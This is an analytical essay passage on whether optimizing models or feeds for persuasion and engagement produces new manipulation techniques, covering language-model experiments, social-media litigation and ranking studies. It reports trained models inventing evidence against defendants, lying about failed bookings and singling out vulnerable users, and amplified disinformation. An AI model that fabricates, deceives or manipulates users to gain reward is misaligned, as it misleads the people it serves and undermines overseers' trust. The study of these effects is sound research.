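The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which describes language models trained to win criminal trials. The study used 1,221 cases heard at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The model in training played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence in each case. Another language model played the juror and gave a probability that the defendant was guilty after each of the prosecutor's three arguments.

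The prosecutors were two versions of the openly available model Qwen3, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's belief at the start, $\mu_3$ is its belief after the third argument, and $r_f$ is a score for setting out the answer in the right format. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty. Wei and colleagues trained each model for 100 steps on 1,121 of the cases and tested it on the other 100.

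The neutral juror started with a belief in guilt of 0.5. The stubborn juror started at 0.1 and was instructed to require overwhelming evidence before moving towards conviction. With the stubborn juror, training increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, both close to the maximum possible shift of 0.9.

The prosecutor also invented more evidence after training. Facing the stubborn juror, it made up about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 steps. In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4-billion-parameter model cited a handwritten confession and a "surveillance video" from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not yet exist, since no trial in the collection took place after 1913.

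The models already made up about one claim per case, so this is amplification. Wei and colleagues also analysed 8,800 games played by the two Qwen models under various prompts, some of which named a single strategy to use. The strategies most strongly associated with conviction included inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe, as well as some acceptable ones, such as logical argument. Training mainly increased the use of strategies that the models already had and that already worked on this juror.

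The evidence that the reward caused the increase in fabrication is fairly good. Fabrication increased during training in both models, and a 14-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern. Fabrication also increased more when the juror was harder to convince. After training with the neutral juror, 73% of test cases contained at least one invented claim, compared with nearly all after training with the stubborn juror.

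Wei and colleagues report no training run with an unrelated reward, but one of their attempted fixes is a partial substitute. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that appeared in a game. After 200 steps, the models used forbidden strategies less than half as often as before, so reinforcement learning on these cases doesn't produce fabrication under every reward. This isn't a neutral comparison, because the penalty directly discouraged those strategies. They also don't report repeating the training with different random seeds, and their confidence intervals come from evaluating the same trained models five times.

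Inventing evidence against a defendant has clear precedents. In the late 1670s, Titus Oates's made-up testimony about a Catholic plot to kill Charles II sent innocent men to their deaths. Telling jurors that only one verdict is possible is ordinary advocacy. The trained prosecutors used a less familiar version of this when they announced that the evidence had pushed the probability of guilt "to over 90%". That may have worked because the juror had to reply with a decimal number, and we have no particular reason to expect it to work on people.

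The juror's instructions also said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true". The juror had no way to check this evidence, so inventing a confession was nearly unbeatable. A human juror who knew the date of the trial would not have believed the surveillance video. Because the experiment had no human jurors, it can't show that any of the prosecutor's techniques exploits human attention.

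### What an audit by strategy can miss

Wei and colleagues tracked changes in the prosecutors' behaviour by having a language model check each game for 42 known strategies, 31 acceptable and 11 forbidden. They don't claim that the forbidden ones cover every kind of misconduct. The model checked only for strategies on the list, so a technique missing from it could have spread unrecorded. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts in 30 games, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own and checked only the forbidden strategies.

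A list can also miss what actually persuades people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday problems with GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim in some of the conversations. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

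Something in the conversations therefore predicts persuasion but is missing from the existing lists. It may be mundane, such as the topic or how much room a person's first rating left for change. Still, an audit that finds more manipulation after training hasn't shown that the manipulation made the model more persuasive.

Penalizing known strategies could help here. When Wei and colleagues penalized the forbidden strategies, training still increased the juror's shift in belief by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger one. Researchers could extend the penalty to all 42 strategies, including the acceptable ones. If persuasion kept rising, the model would be using either something not on the list or a listed strategy in a form that the auditing model no longer recognized. People would have to read the messages to find out which.

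### A field test with real clicks

Meta tested its ad-writing model for Facebook on a real audience, which avoids the problem of a simulated one. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* reports a ten-week field test in early 2024, in which Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of two text generators. Meta had trained one, AdLlama, to write ads that get clicks, and the other only to imitate selected examples of good ads. Advertisers typed in their own text, saw suggested variations and chose which to run.

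Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher in relative terms, an increase from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The study's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate.

The comparison is close to the one the second criterion requires, since both models started from the same version of Llama 2 and only one trained on clicks. But Meta's researchers don't report how the text changed, such as whether AdLlama's ads included more questions or deadlines, or withheld more information. Without that description, nobody can search for earlier uses of the technique.

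There may not have been a single winning technique. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, and Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best. The best of a larger set tends to be better even if the average is no better, so some of the extra clicks may have come from having more variations to choose from.

The way Meta trained the model also makes a new technique unlikely. The reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of ad texts, all written by people. It could learn which cues had drawn more clicks, but the data contained no evidence about cues that no advertiser had tried. Meta's researchers describe the training as a single round on historical data. They suggest that a system that kept learning from the results of its own ads might discover formats absent from that data.

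They also found that after too much training, the texts kept scoring higher with the reward model but became irrelevant or repetitive, so they picked an earlier version. Like the surveillance video, these texts were unusual because training had exploited a weakness in the substitute for a human audience. This is the first explanation to rule out when optimization produces something that no person would write.

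Meta could learn much more by applying the residual test to the texts it already has. If familiar cues explained the difference in clicks, AdLlama would only be better at ordinary copywriting.

### Models that learned to please users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest thing to emergence in this literature. The experiment started with a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, who rated each conversation with the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made the approved replies more likely, and the cycle repeated.

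In one setting, users asked the model to book things such as flights. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of it, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or steal.

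Williams and colleagues describe the starting model as almost entirely unproblematic in most of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Lying about bookings looks more like emergence. In a setting about politics, the model already often flattered users by agreeing with them and came to do so more often, which is amplification.

But a starting model that was "almost entirely unproblematic" could still have lied occasionally. If it lied in 1 conversation in 1,000, it would lie about 13 times in a single pass through the 12,800 different opening situations for bookings alone, and training could build on those cases. The method tried new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies. Williams and colleagues were surprised that this was enough, and suggest that training may have reinforced subtle changes to harmless replies that earned better ratings.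 Lying would then have emerged in stages, and a reader could look for signs of this in the early rounds, where the model might fail to mention the error before it starts lying about it.

The model also learned which users to deceive. In a version of the experiment where only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, it behaved badly with those users and normally with nearly everyone else. A random sample can easily miss this behavior. A check of 100 conversations would include none of these vulnerable users about 13% of the time, and usually no more than three. Because a technique includes the conditions under which the model uses it, researchers have to sample each kind of user separately, before and after training.

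All of these techniques have human precedents. Shop assistants talk customers out of things that aren't in stock, and dishonest agents claim to have placed orders they haven't. Swindlers keep "sucker lists" of people who have fallen for a fraud before. Picking out the victims was also fairly easy here, because the researchers had another language model write hints of gullibility or dependence into the vulnerable users' descriptions.

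### Models that competed for audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to beat rivals at selling products, winning votes and attracting attention on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message most people chose. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people would think of the messages.

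*Moloch's Bargain* is best known for reporting large relative increases in bad behaviour, such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media. The underlying rates are less dramatic. The table gives the percentage of messages in which another language model detected each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
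| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harm on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Every behaviour was present before training, so all of the increases are amplification. Llama's social media disinformation fell. Each model trained for a single round on half of the roughly 2,000 messages per task that it had written before training. A technique missing from those messages had no direct way to spread, so the method made emergence unlikely.

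Some of the changes may also be unrelated to competition. Qwen's trained sales pitches won only 50.5% of contests against the untrained model's. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, misrepresentation increased from about 9 pitches to 13, which could easily be chance. Training a copy on an unrelated reward would show how much these rates change without training for competition.

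El and Zou did check one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 paired comparisons, or 56.2%. Misrepresentation can't explain much of this preference. It affected only about 0.3% more of the descriptions after training, and even if all of those had won, the win rate would have risen by less than half a point. Something else appealed to people, but the audit looked only for misrepresentation in this task and didn't identify it. Better organization or a livelier tone, both long used by copywriters, would be enough to explain the preference.

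Later work on agents with competing interests confirms that deception can be common from the start. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against one another deceived without permission at a rate above 0.84 before they had begun to adapt. Someone who measured only the adapted agents might have wrongly concluded that competition had made them deceptive.

Optimization doesn't always amplify an existing technique either. The untrained agents in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* had a deception rate of 51%, and training that rewarded business outcomes produced no clear increase. The estimates rose by up to 8 points, which could be due to chance. The mix of kinds of lies also changed little, so there was no sign of a new kind.

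### Recall from training data

None of these experiments produced a technique without an obvious human precedent, though we can't tell from Meta's or from El and Zou's which techniques succeeded. Even if a technique clearly emerged under optimization, a model trained on human text may have recalled it rather than discovered it.

Such a model was trained on sales letters, trial transcripts and novels about swindlers. It can imitate all of them, but it rarely does so unprompted because its developer then trained it to be helpful and honest. A low rate before optimization may therefore result from this later training, even if the model had already learned the technique. When Williams and colleagues rewarded their safety-trained model for lying, they may have mostly undone its safety training. They could check by measuring how often the Llama model lies about bookings before that training.

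An easier check is to ask the untrained model in plain words to use the technique. If it can write a convincing false booking confirmation on request, the technique was available before optimization. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they told their models to use a single named strategy. If the model fails, that is weaker evidence, because a different request might have worked.

The most direct control is to train one model on a large collection of text and another on the same collection without any example or description of the technique, then optimize both against the same audience. If only the first model arrives at the technique, it probably recalled it from the training data. If both do, the second has rediscovered it, which would show that optimization can find human techniques absent from the training data.

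Removing a technique completely from training data is very hard. The curiosity-gap headline, for example, appears in old advertisements, parodies, marketing courses and complaints about clickbait, in many languages. A search for typical phrases would miss much of this. Before optimizing the second model, researchers would have to check that it couldn't explain the technique, recognize it or finish a half-written example. They would also have to remove a similar amount of text about an unrelated technique from a third model's data, to see whether losing that much text makes a model worse at writing in general. This is expensive, but small models might be good enough for a first attempt.

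Recall can also enter through a simulated audience. A simulated juror or customer has learned from human writing how people respond, so it will tend to be persuaded by whatever that writing presents as persuasive. It is unlikely to share a human weakness that nobody has described, so a model trained against it is unlikely to be rewarded for exploiting that weakness. Training against simulated audiences therefore favours rediscovering known techniques, along with exploiting quirks of the simulation that people don't share.

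Researchers could test the method by planting a quirk on purpose. For instance, they could make the simulated juror more likely to convict whenever an argument mentions exactly two colours. No manual of persuasion recommends this, so recall would be of little help. If training finds the quirk, that shows the method can discover a technique that isn't in human writing, at least when the technique is this simple. Researchers could then make the quirk rarer or give it several parts, and see at what point training stops finding it.

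This would measure how good the search is, but it would reveal nothing about people. Finding an unknown human weakness requires real human responses. It is easier to tell whether a technique was recalled if the search against human participants begins without any human-written material.

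## Third criterion: no designer's intent, and why origins are hard to assign

On a commercial platform, people choose what the software optimizes, make most of the content it ranks, and study the results. Someone who claims that optimization discovered a technique usually argues that no designer intended it. To judge that argument, we need to know who counts as a designer and what it means to intend a technique.

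### Goal, technique and keeping

A video app might come to favour clips that stop just before the ending, so that viewers watch again to see what they missed. Its designers could have intended any of three things.

The designers may have intended only the goal. A manager asks for more time spent, engineers rank clips by predicted watch time, and the cut-off clips rise though nobody at the company thought about endings. Choosing the goal doesn't count against a machine discovery, because somebody chooses the goal of every optimizing system. DeepMind's engineers wanted AlphaZero to win at chess, but they didn't choose its moves.

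The designers may have intended the technique itself. Perhaps an employee noticed that people replay a clip when they miss the end, and built a tool that trims endings. If this happened before the optimization began, the claim that optimization discovered the technique is false, because a person had the idea and the software at most showed how well it worked.

The designers may instead have intended to keep the technique after a test showed that it worked. For example, an analyst might see that trimmed clips do well, work out why, and persuade the company to leave the ranking alone. That decision makes the company more responsible for what follows, but it came after the discovery, so it can't show whether a person or the software made the discovery. The creators who trimmed their clips may have used the technique knowingly.

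Evidence of intent therefore needs a date. A memo that proposes trimmed endings is evidence of a human idea if it was written before any test, but one written a month after the test may only explain the results.

A designer can also intend a cue without foreseeing the response to it. Since a technique includes both the cue and the response, the designer may have invented only part of it.

### Infinite scroll and autoplay

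The interface designer Aza Raskin usually gets the credit for infinite scroll, which he worked on in 2006. The argument at the time was that readers shouldn't have to ask for more when software could load it automatically. He has since said he regrets what it became. On this account, he intended the cue, a page with no end, and hoped it would make reading smoother, but he didn't intend people to keep going long after they would have chosen to stop.

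Somebody later noticed that endless pages had this effect, perhaps a designer watching people use an app, or someone running an A/B test in which time spent rose more than anyone had expected. In the second case, it would be fair to say that the response was discovered through measurement but a person had designed the cue, which is a much smaller claim than that a machine invented infinite scroll.

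The designers of autoplay are more likely to have foreseen its effect. Netflix began starting the next episode by itself in 2012, and YouTube made autoplay its default in 2015. It is easy to guess that people will watch more if the next video plays unless they stop it, and television channels had long run one programme into the next. The designers may not have foreseen how compulsive the viewing would become for some people, and no public history of the feature seems to settle whether they did.

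People built both features, and neither came out of an automated search, though companies may have kept them because of test results. Even so, they are central to the recent court cases, which have produced most of the new evidence about what platforms intended.

### What the trials put on record

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. The jury decided that the companies were negligent in designing their platforms, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn of the risks (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). It awarded $3 million in compensation and then another $3 million in punitive damages. The punitive award followed a finding of malice, oppression or fraud, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media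 Addiction Trial* (2026).

The verdict has stood so far. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, ended in early November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* also reports that Meta agreed in August to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory. The next test cases are due in March 2027, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuits over alleged addictive Snapchat design*.

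None of these outcomes shows who thought of a technique. A company can be negligent in using a feature someone else invented, and it can know that a design is dangerous without having planned the danger. The verdict is mainly evidence that the companies kept features after learning about their effects.

The internal documents give more evidence about intent. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in a separate federal case, and on 29 June the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted many of the documents in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Some concern the goal. In one email, Meta's finance chief asked for updates on a target of millions of teenage users, and in another message an employee wrote that "top down directives drive it all towards making sure people keep coming back".

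Other documents concern what Meta knew. In 2019, Mark Zuckerberg received emails with research on problematic use, and in a deposition he agreed that Meta knew it was a real issue for a meaningful portion of users. Instagram and its main features were years old by 2019, so this is evidence about Meta's decision to keep those features rather than its intent in designing them.

The closest thing to an admission about technique is an employee's remark that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology to promote product engagement". But the court's order doesn't identify the weaknesses or the features, and the remark could describe either a plan or what a worried employee saw in the finished product. Another employee worried that "driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". This employee seems to be describing a design that changed to meet a goal, in a direction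 nobody had chosen.

In 2018, Meta told the BBC that wanting to make its products addictive played no part in their design. The court found a genuine dispute over whether such statements were false. The denial could be true of everyone's intentions even if the measured goals favoured whatever made people use the apps compulsively. A 2023 Instagram presentation gives the denial some support. Teenagers who said that social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to have deleted Instagram, so the company could lose users through compulsive use.

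### How litigation selects its evidence

The quotations are a poor sample of what Meta's employees thought. Suppose a company's staff write 10 million messages about its products, and 1 in 100,000 calls a product addictive. Lawyers who search for the word will find 100 such messages, which is plenty for a trial. The messages would be genuine and would show that some employees held this view, but not how common it was.

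Courts also filter the evidence. When ruling on a motion for summary judgment, a judge has to read the evidence in favour of the side opposing it, which was the states in the case of Meta's motion. Both sides also asked to keep documents sealed, and the judge found many of the requests too broad.

Lawyers then quote selectively from the rulings. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which is on the plaintiff's side, published the part of Kuhl's June decision that refers to Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. In the full sentence, Kuhl found *substantial evidence* of this in support of the punitive damages. Under that standard, a judge can find that the jury had enough evidence for its conclusion without agreeing with it.

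The law also affects which features get examined. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore had good reason to focus on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than on particular posts, as Scientific American describes in *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. In the states' case, the court limited the harmful-design claims to features that alter people's appearance, features for restricting time spent, and Instagram's multiple accounts.

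These court cases mostly concern features that engineers built by hand. A recommender might still have learned to exploit a weakness that no engineer had described, so if the court records contain no sign of a machine-discovered technique, that is weak evidence that none exists.

The records are slightly more informative about human plans. The plaintiffs' lawyers had every reason to look for a memo proposing a particular trick to hook teenagers. The quoted documents contain much about goals and effects but few such proposals, which suggests that people either rarely planned such tricks or rarely wrote the plans down. The many settlements make it harder to find out, because the executives due to testify in the second Los Angeles trial never did.

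### What the European Commission found

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their design, whatever they intended. The European Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings on this in 2026.

In its preliminary findings against TikTok in February, the European Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender as addictive design features (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

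The July findings against Meta deal more directly with optimization. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission said that Meta had disregarded information about how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. If so, Meta intended the goal but didn't examine how its systems reached it. In that case, it can't have planned the particular techniques its ranking promotes, although it may have deliberately avoided examining them.

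The November findings concern TikTok's "For You" feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, including videos about sadness or body image. *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, from the Czech broadcaster ČT24, adds that pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to a user's request to see less of something. People at TikTok could decide how much weight to give each signal, but the system can keep serving sad videos to a user who lingers on them without anyone having chosen sadness as a theme. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm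 in breach of DSA*.

The Commission had access to internal data and documents that most researchers don't, but its findings are an investigator's views before the companies have given their full defence. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legality and function of the findings against Meta. Findings by lawmakers need similar caution. The *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, repeats the California legislature's finding that the evolution of feeds had created "addictive features". This counts as a single finding even though it appears in two documents, and it doesn't show how the features came about.

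### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

So far "designer" has meant someone who works for the platform, but most of a feed's content comes from outside. The platform's staff, the creators, the ranking algorithm and the audience respond to one another, a process called *co-evolution*. Facebook's 2018 change is one of the better-documented cases because The Wall Street Journal published internal papers about it in 2021.

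During 2017, Facebook's staff saw that people were commenting and sharing less. In January 2018, the company announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" and presented the change as good for users' well-being. Internally, it scored a like at one point, a plain reshare at five, and a substantial comment at thirty. A post that started an argument could therefore score far higher than one that people quietly enjoyed.

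Creators soon worked this out. That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to Facebook about an article on things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. He complained that gentler material did badly and that his staff felt pressured to make worse content. In Poland, one political party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to go from half negative posts to 80% negative.

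The published papers don't measure the next step in the loop, but it can be inferred from how such systems work. The ranking model learns to predict comments from past comments. When publishers and parties post more provocations, more of the model's new training data comes from reactions to them, so the next version should get better at recognizing what provokes whom. Creators then see the new results and adjust again.

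Facebook's designers also responded. Staff proposed removing the extra boost for posts predicted to be reshared through long chains of people, and by spring 2020 Facebook had removed it for posts about civic life and health. Audiences probably changed too, since people get used to a provocation and creators then have to vary or strengthen it, but nobody seems to have measured that in this case.

The evidence that creators played a part is suggestive but not conclusive. The 80% figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has turned nasty has a motive to blame an algorithm. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed.

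Nothing published suggests that Facebook's staff intended to make Polish politics angrier, so the third criterion is met if it covers only the platform's designers. But the party's staff did intend the technique. They knew how to attack opponents before 2018, and the ranking change gave them a reason to do it more. Anyone claiming machine discovery therefore has to rule out intent among creators as well as employees, which is much harder because a platform may have a few thousand engineers and many millions of creators.

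### Shares that add up to 200%

Dividing the credit, say 60% to the algorithm and 40% to the creators, doesn't settle such a case. A simple numerical example shows why.

Suppose that a new kind of quarrelsome post makes up 40 of every 1,000 posts that people see. Such posts appear only if creators try new formats and the ranking also promotes the formats that draw comments.

| Posts of the new kind per 1,000 seen | Creators keep to old formats | Creators try new formats |
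|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 0 | 0 |
| Feed ranked by predicted comments | 0 | 40 |

Taking away the ranking removes all 40 posts, so the ranking seems responsible for 100% of them. Taking away the creators' variation also removes all 40, so the creators seem responsible for 100% as well. Write $v(CR)$ for the number of posts with both causes present, and $v(C)$ and $v(R)$ for the number with only the creators' variation or only the ranking. The two shares are then

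$$\frac{v(CR)-v(R)}{v(CR)}+\frac{v(CR)-v(C)}{v(CR)}=\frac{40-0}{40}+\frac{40-0}{40}=200\%$$

The arithmetic is correct. Each share is a sensible measure of what would change if one cause were missing, and the same 40 posts count toward both shares.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, makes the shares add up to 100%. It averages what each cause adds across every possible order of introducing the causes. Here, whichever comes first, the creators or the ranking, adds 0 posts and the other then adds 40, so each gets an average of 20 posts, or 50%.

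This equal split is a convention that comes from the decision to treat both orders alike, not a finding about the platform. If we count the creator who made the first quarrelsome post separately from the creators who copied it, and the format needs the originator, the copiers and the ranking, each gets a third. The ranking's share drops from 50% to 33%, although nothing on the platform has changed.

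The numbers are usually less tidy. Suppose that 10 such posts per 1,000 appear even in a chronological feed when creators try new formats. Removing the ranking then eliminates 30 of the 40 posts, or 75%, while removing the creators' variation still eliminates all 40, so the shares add up to 175%. The Shapley rule assigns 25 posts to the creators and 15 to the ranking. An experiment could confirm that the ranking adds 30 posts, given these creators, but not that its fair share is 15.

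Shares can also add up to less than 100%. If two creators think of the same format independently and either would have been enough to spread it, removing one changes nothing, so each gets a share of 0% although both had the idea. This may be common on a platform with millions of creators, so showing that no particular person was necessary for a technique doesn't show that nobody thought of it.

Judge Kuhl faced the same problem in K.G.M.'s case. Meta argued that infinite scroll merely led K.G.M. to content, and that the content caused any harm. She needed videos to scroll through, but she might have stopped sooner without infinite scroll. In a pretrial ruling, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) held that a feature that impelled her to keep watching could still give rise to liability. It cited earlier decisions against granting immunity just because a claim wouldn't have arisen without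 other people's content. The jury had to decide whether the features were a "substantial factor" in the harm, and several causes can be substantial factors at once.

Kuhl's June ruling went further in separating the features from the content. As MediaPost reported in *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that Meta's features caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". That is a stronger claim than that the features were necessary. It suggests that other content would have caused much the same harm, which an experiment could test by varying the content while keeping the features the same.

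The jury found Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). Courts need shares that add up to 100% because somebody has to pay each dollar of the damages. The split is a judgement about the two companies' responsibility, not a measurement of how much each one's design contributed.

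### Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one

Experiments can still measure the effect of changing one cause while holding the others fixed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter's ranking, without the company's help, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who took part 1,730 times in total. Each time, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown the user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet.

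In the algorithmic feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% and 38%, respectively. After reading the algorithmic feed, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents.

The survey also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. They rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). This is evidence of an exploit, since the algorithm was choosing political tweets that people engage with but say they would rather not see.

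More than half of the political tweets in the chronological feed were already angry, so the ranking algorithm selected more of what many people were already posting. The increase is not evidence that the algorithm discovered anything. As in most of the language-model experiments, optimization made a familiar technique more common.

The chronological feed also doesn't show what Twitter would have been like without ranking. People had been writing for a ranked feed for years, and whatever they had learned from it affected both sets of tweets. Suppose that only 40% of political tweets would have been angry if Twitter had never ranked anything. The full effect of ranking would be 22 percentage points, but the experiment would measure only the 10 that come from selection, not the 12 that come from creators' habits. Milli and colleagues make the same point without numbers and suggest that the long-term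 effects may be larger than the ones they measured.

Running the experiment for longer wouldn't fix this by itself. Guess and colleagues changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for up to three months in 2020 and found no significant effect on hostility between political sides. But only some users got chronological feeds, and creators kept writing for everyone else. As long as researchers assign feeds to individual users, a creator's overall audience barely changes, so creators have about as much reason to provoke it as before.

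### Scripted accounts and parallel audiences

An auditor can also replace the user with a script. The auditor sets up two identical accounts, has one linger on videos about depression and the other skip them, and compares what the platform serves next. Any consistent difference must come from the system's reaction to that behaviour, because the accounts are otherwise the same. Amnesty International has used accounts posing as teenagers to study TikTok. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty's finding that the feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content.

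A more elaborate version separates the recommender's effect from that of the user's own choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had automated accounts on YouTube repeat the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then kept following the person's actual history, while others followed only the recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the people had chosen, especially when those people watched a lot of it. So in that period, users' own preferences accounted for more of the partisan viewing than the recommender did.

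The two results don't conflict, since they concern different platforms and different kinds of content. But no scripted account can show that a technique works on people, because a script follows its instructions whether or not the content would make a person angry, curious or bored. These audits show what a system serves in response to a given behaviour, and researchers still need to test whether real people behave that way.

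A third method is to start several audiences afresh and let each develop separately. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this by inviting 14,341 people to a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. Some people chose songs without knowing what others liked. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where people could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

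The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere. One song ranked 26th among the people who chose independently, first in one of the worlds, and 40th in another. Someone who saw only the world where it ranked first might have looked for something in the song itself to explain its success.

The same method could test a claim about attention. Researchers would give each of eight new audiences the same pool of videos and the same untrained recommender. If one format came to dominate in all eight, that would be good reason to think it exploits something general in how people respond. If it dominated in only one, much of its success would be due to early luck, and its popularity on a real platform would be poor evidence that the algorithm had found a human weakness.

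This again leaves out the creators, because the pool of songs was fixed. Researchers could let creators post in each world and keep them from seeing the other worlds, but that would be expensive. The creators would also bring what they had learned on existing platforms, so only the audiences would be starting afresh.

### Measuring the creators' response

To include the creators, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities and wait. Suppose a new platform opens in 20 language communities that rarely read each other's posts. For a year, it ranks posts by watch time in ten communities chosen at random and shows them in chronological order in the other ten.

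If a new format appears in all ten ranked communities and in none of the ten chronological ones, the probability of that split arising by chance is 1 in 184,756. If it appears in seven ranked communities and three chronological ones, a gap at least that large in favour of ranking would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Twenty communities are therefore enough to detect only a strong effect. Creators who copy a format across languages would also make the comparison less clear.

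European regulators may produce a rough version of this experiment. According to ČT24, the Commission wants TikTok to stop using watch time as a criterion for recommendations and to give more weight to what users say they want. If TikTok did so only in the EU, watch time would stop counting for nearly all of Finnish-language creators' audience, while most English-language creators would hardly notice. Researchers could see whether formats built to hold viewers to the last second declined more in Finnish than in English. The languages would not be randomly assigned, but the comparison would show how working creators respond, which Milli and colleagues could not.

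Even this would measure how much creators' formats depend on ranking, and not who thought of them.

### Whether "who found it" has an answer

One reasonable response is that the question has no single answer. The staff chose a goal, creators supplied variations, the ranking selected among them and the audience reacted. Each step depended on the others, so credit can't be divided into shares that add up to 100%, and there may have been no moment when anyone or anything discovered the technique. On this view, asking who found a format is a habit left over from patents and prizes, where an institution has to name someone.

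We can instead ask narrower questions, which do have answers. For the clips that stop before the ending, we could ask who uploaded the first one and whether that person expected people to replay it. We could also ask whether such clips would have spread in a chronological feed, whether other creators would have come up with them within a year, and whether anybody at the company had described the technique before the ranking began to favour it.

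The reply seems right to me to the extent that a claim of discovery usually depends on only one or two of these questions.

 The uploader's intentions matter most. If the first uploader trimmed the ending on purpose, a person had the idea and the ranking spread it.

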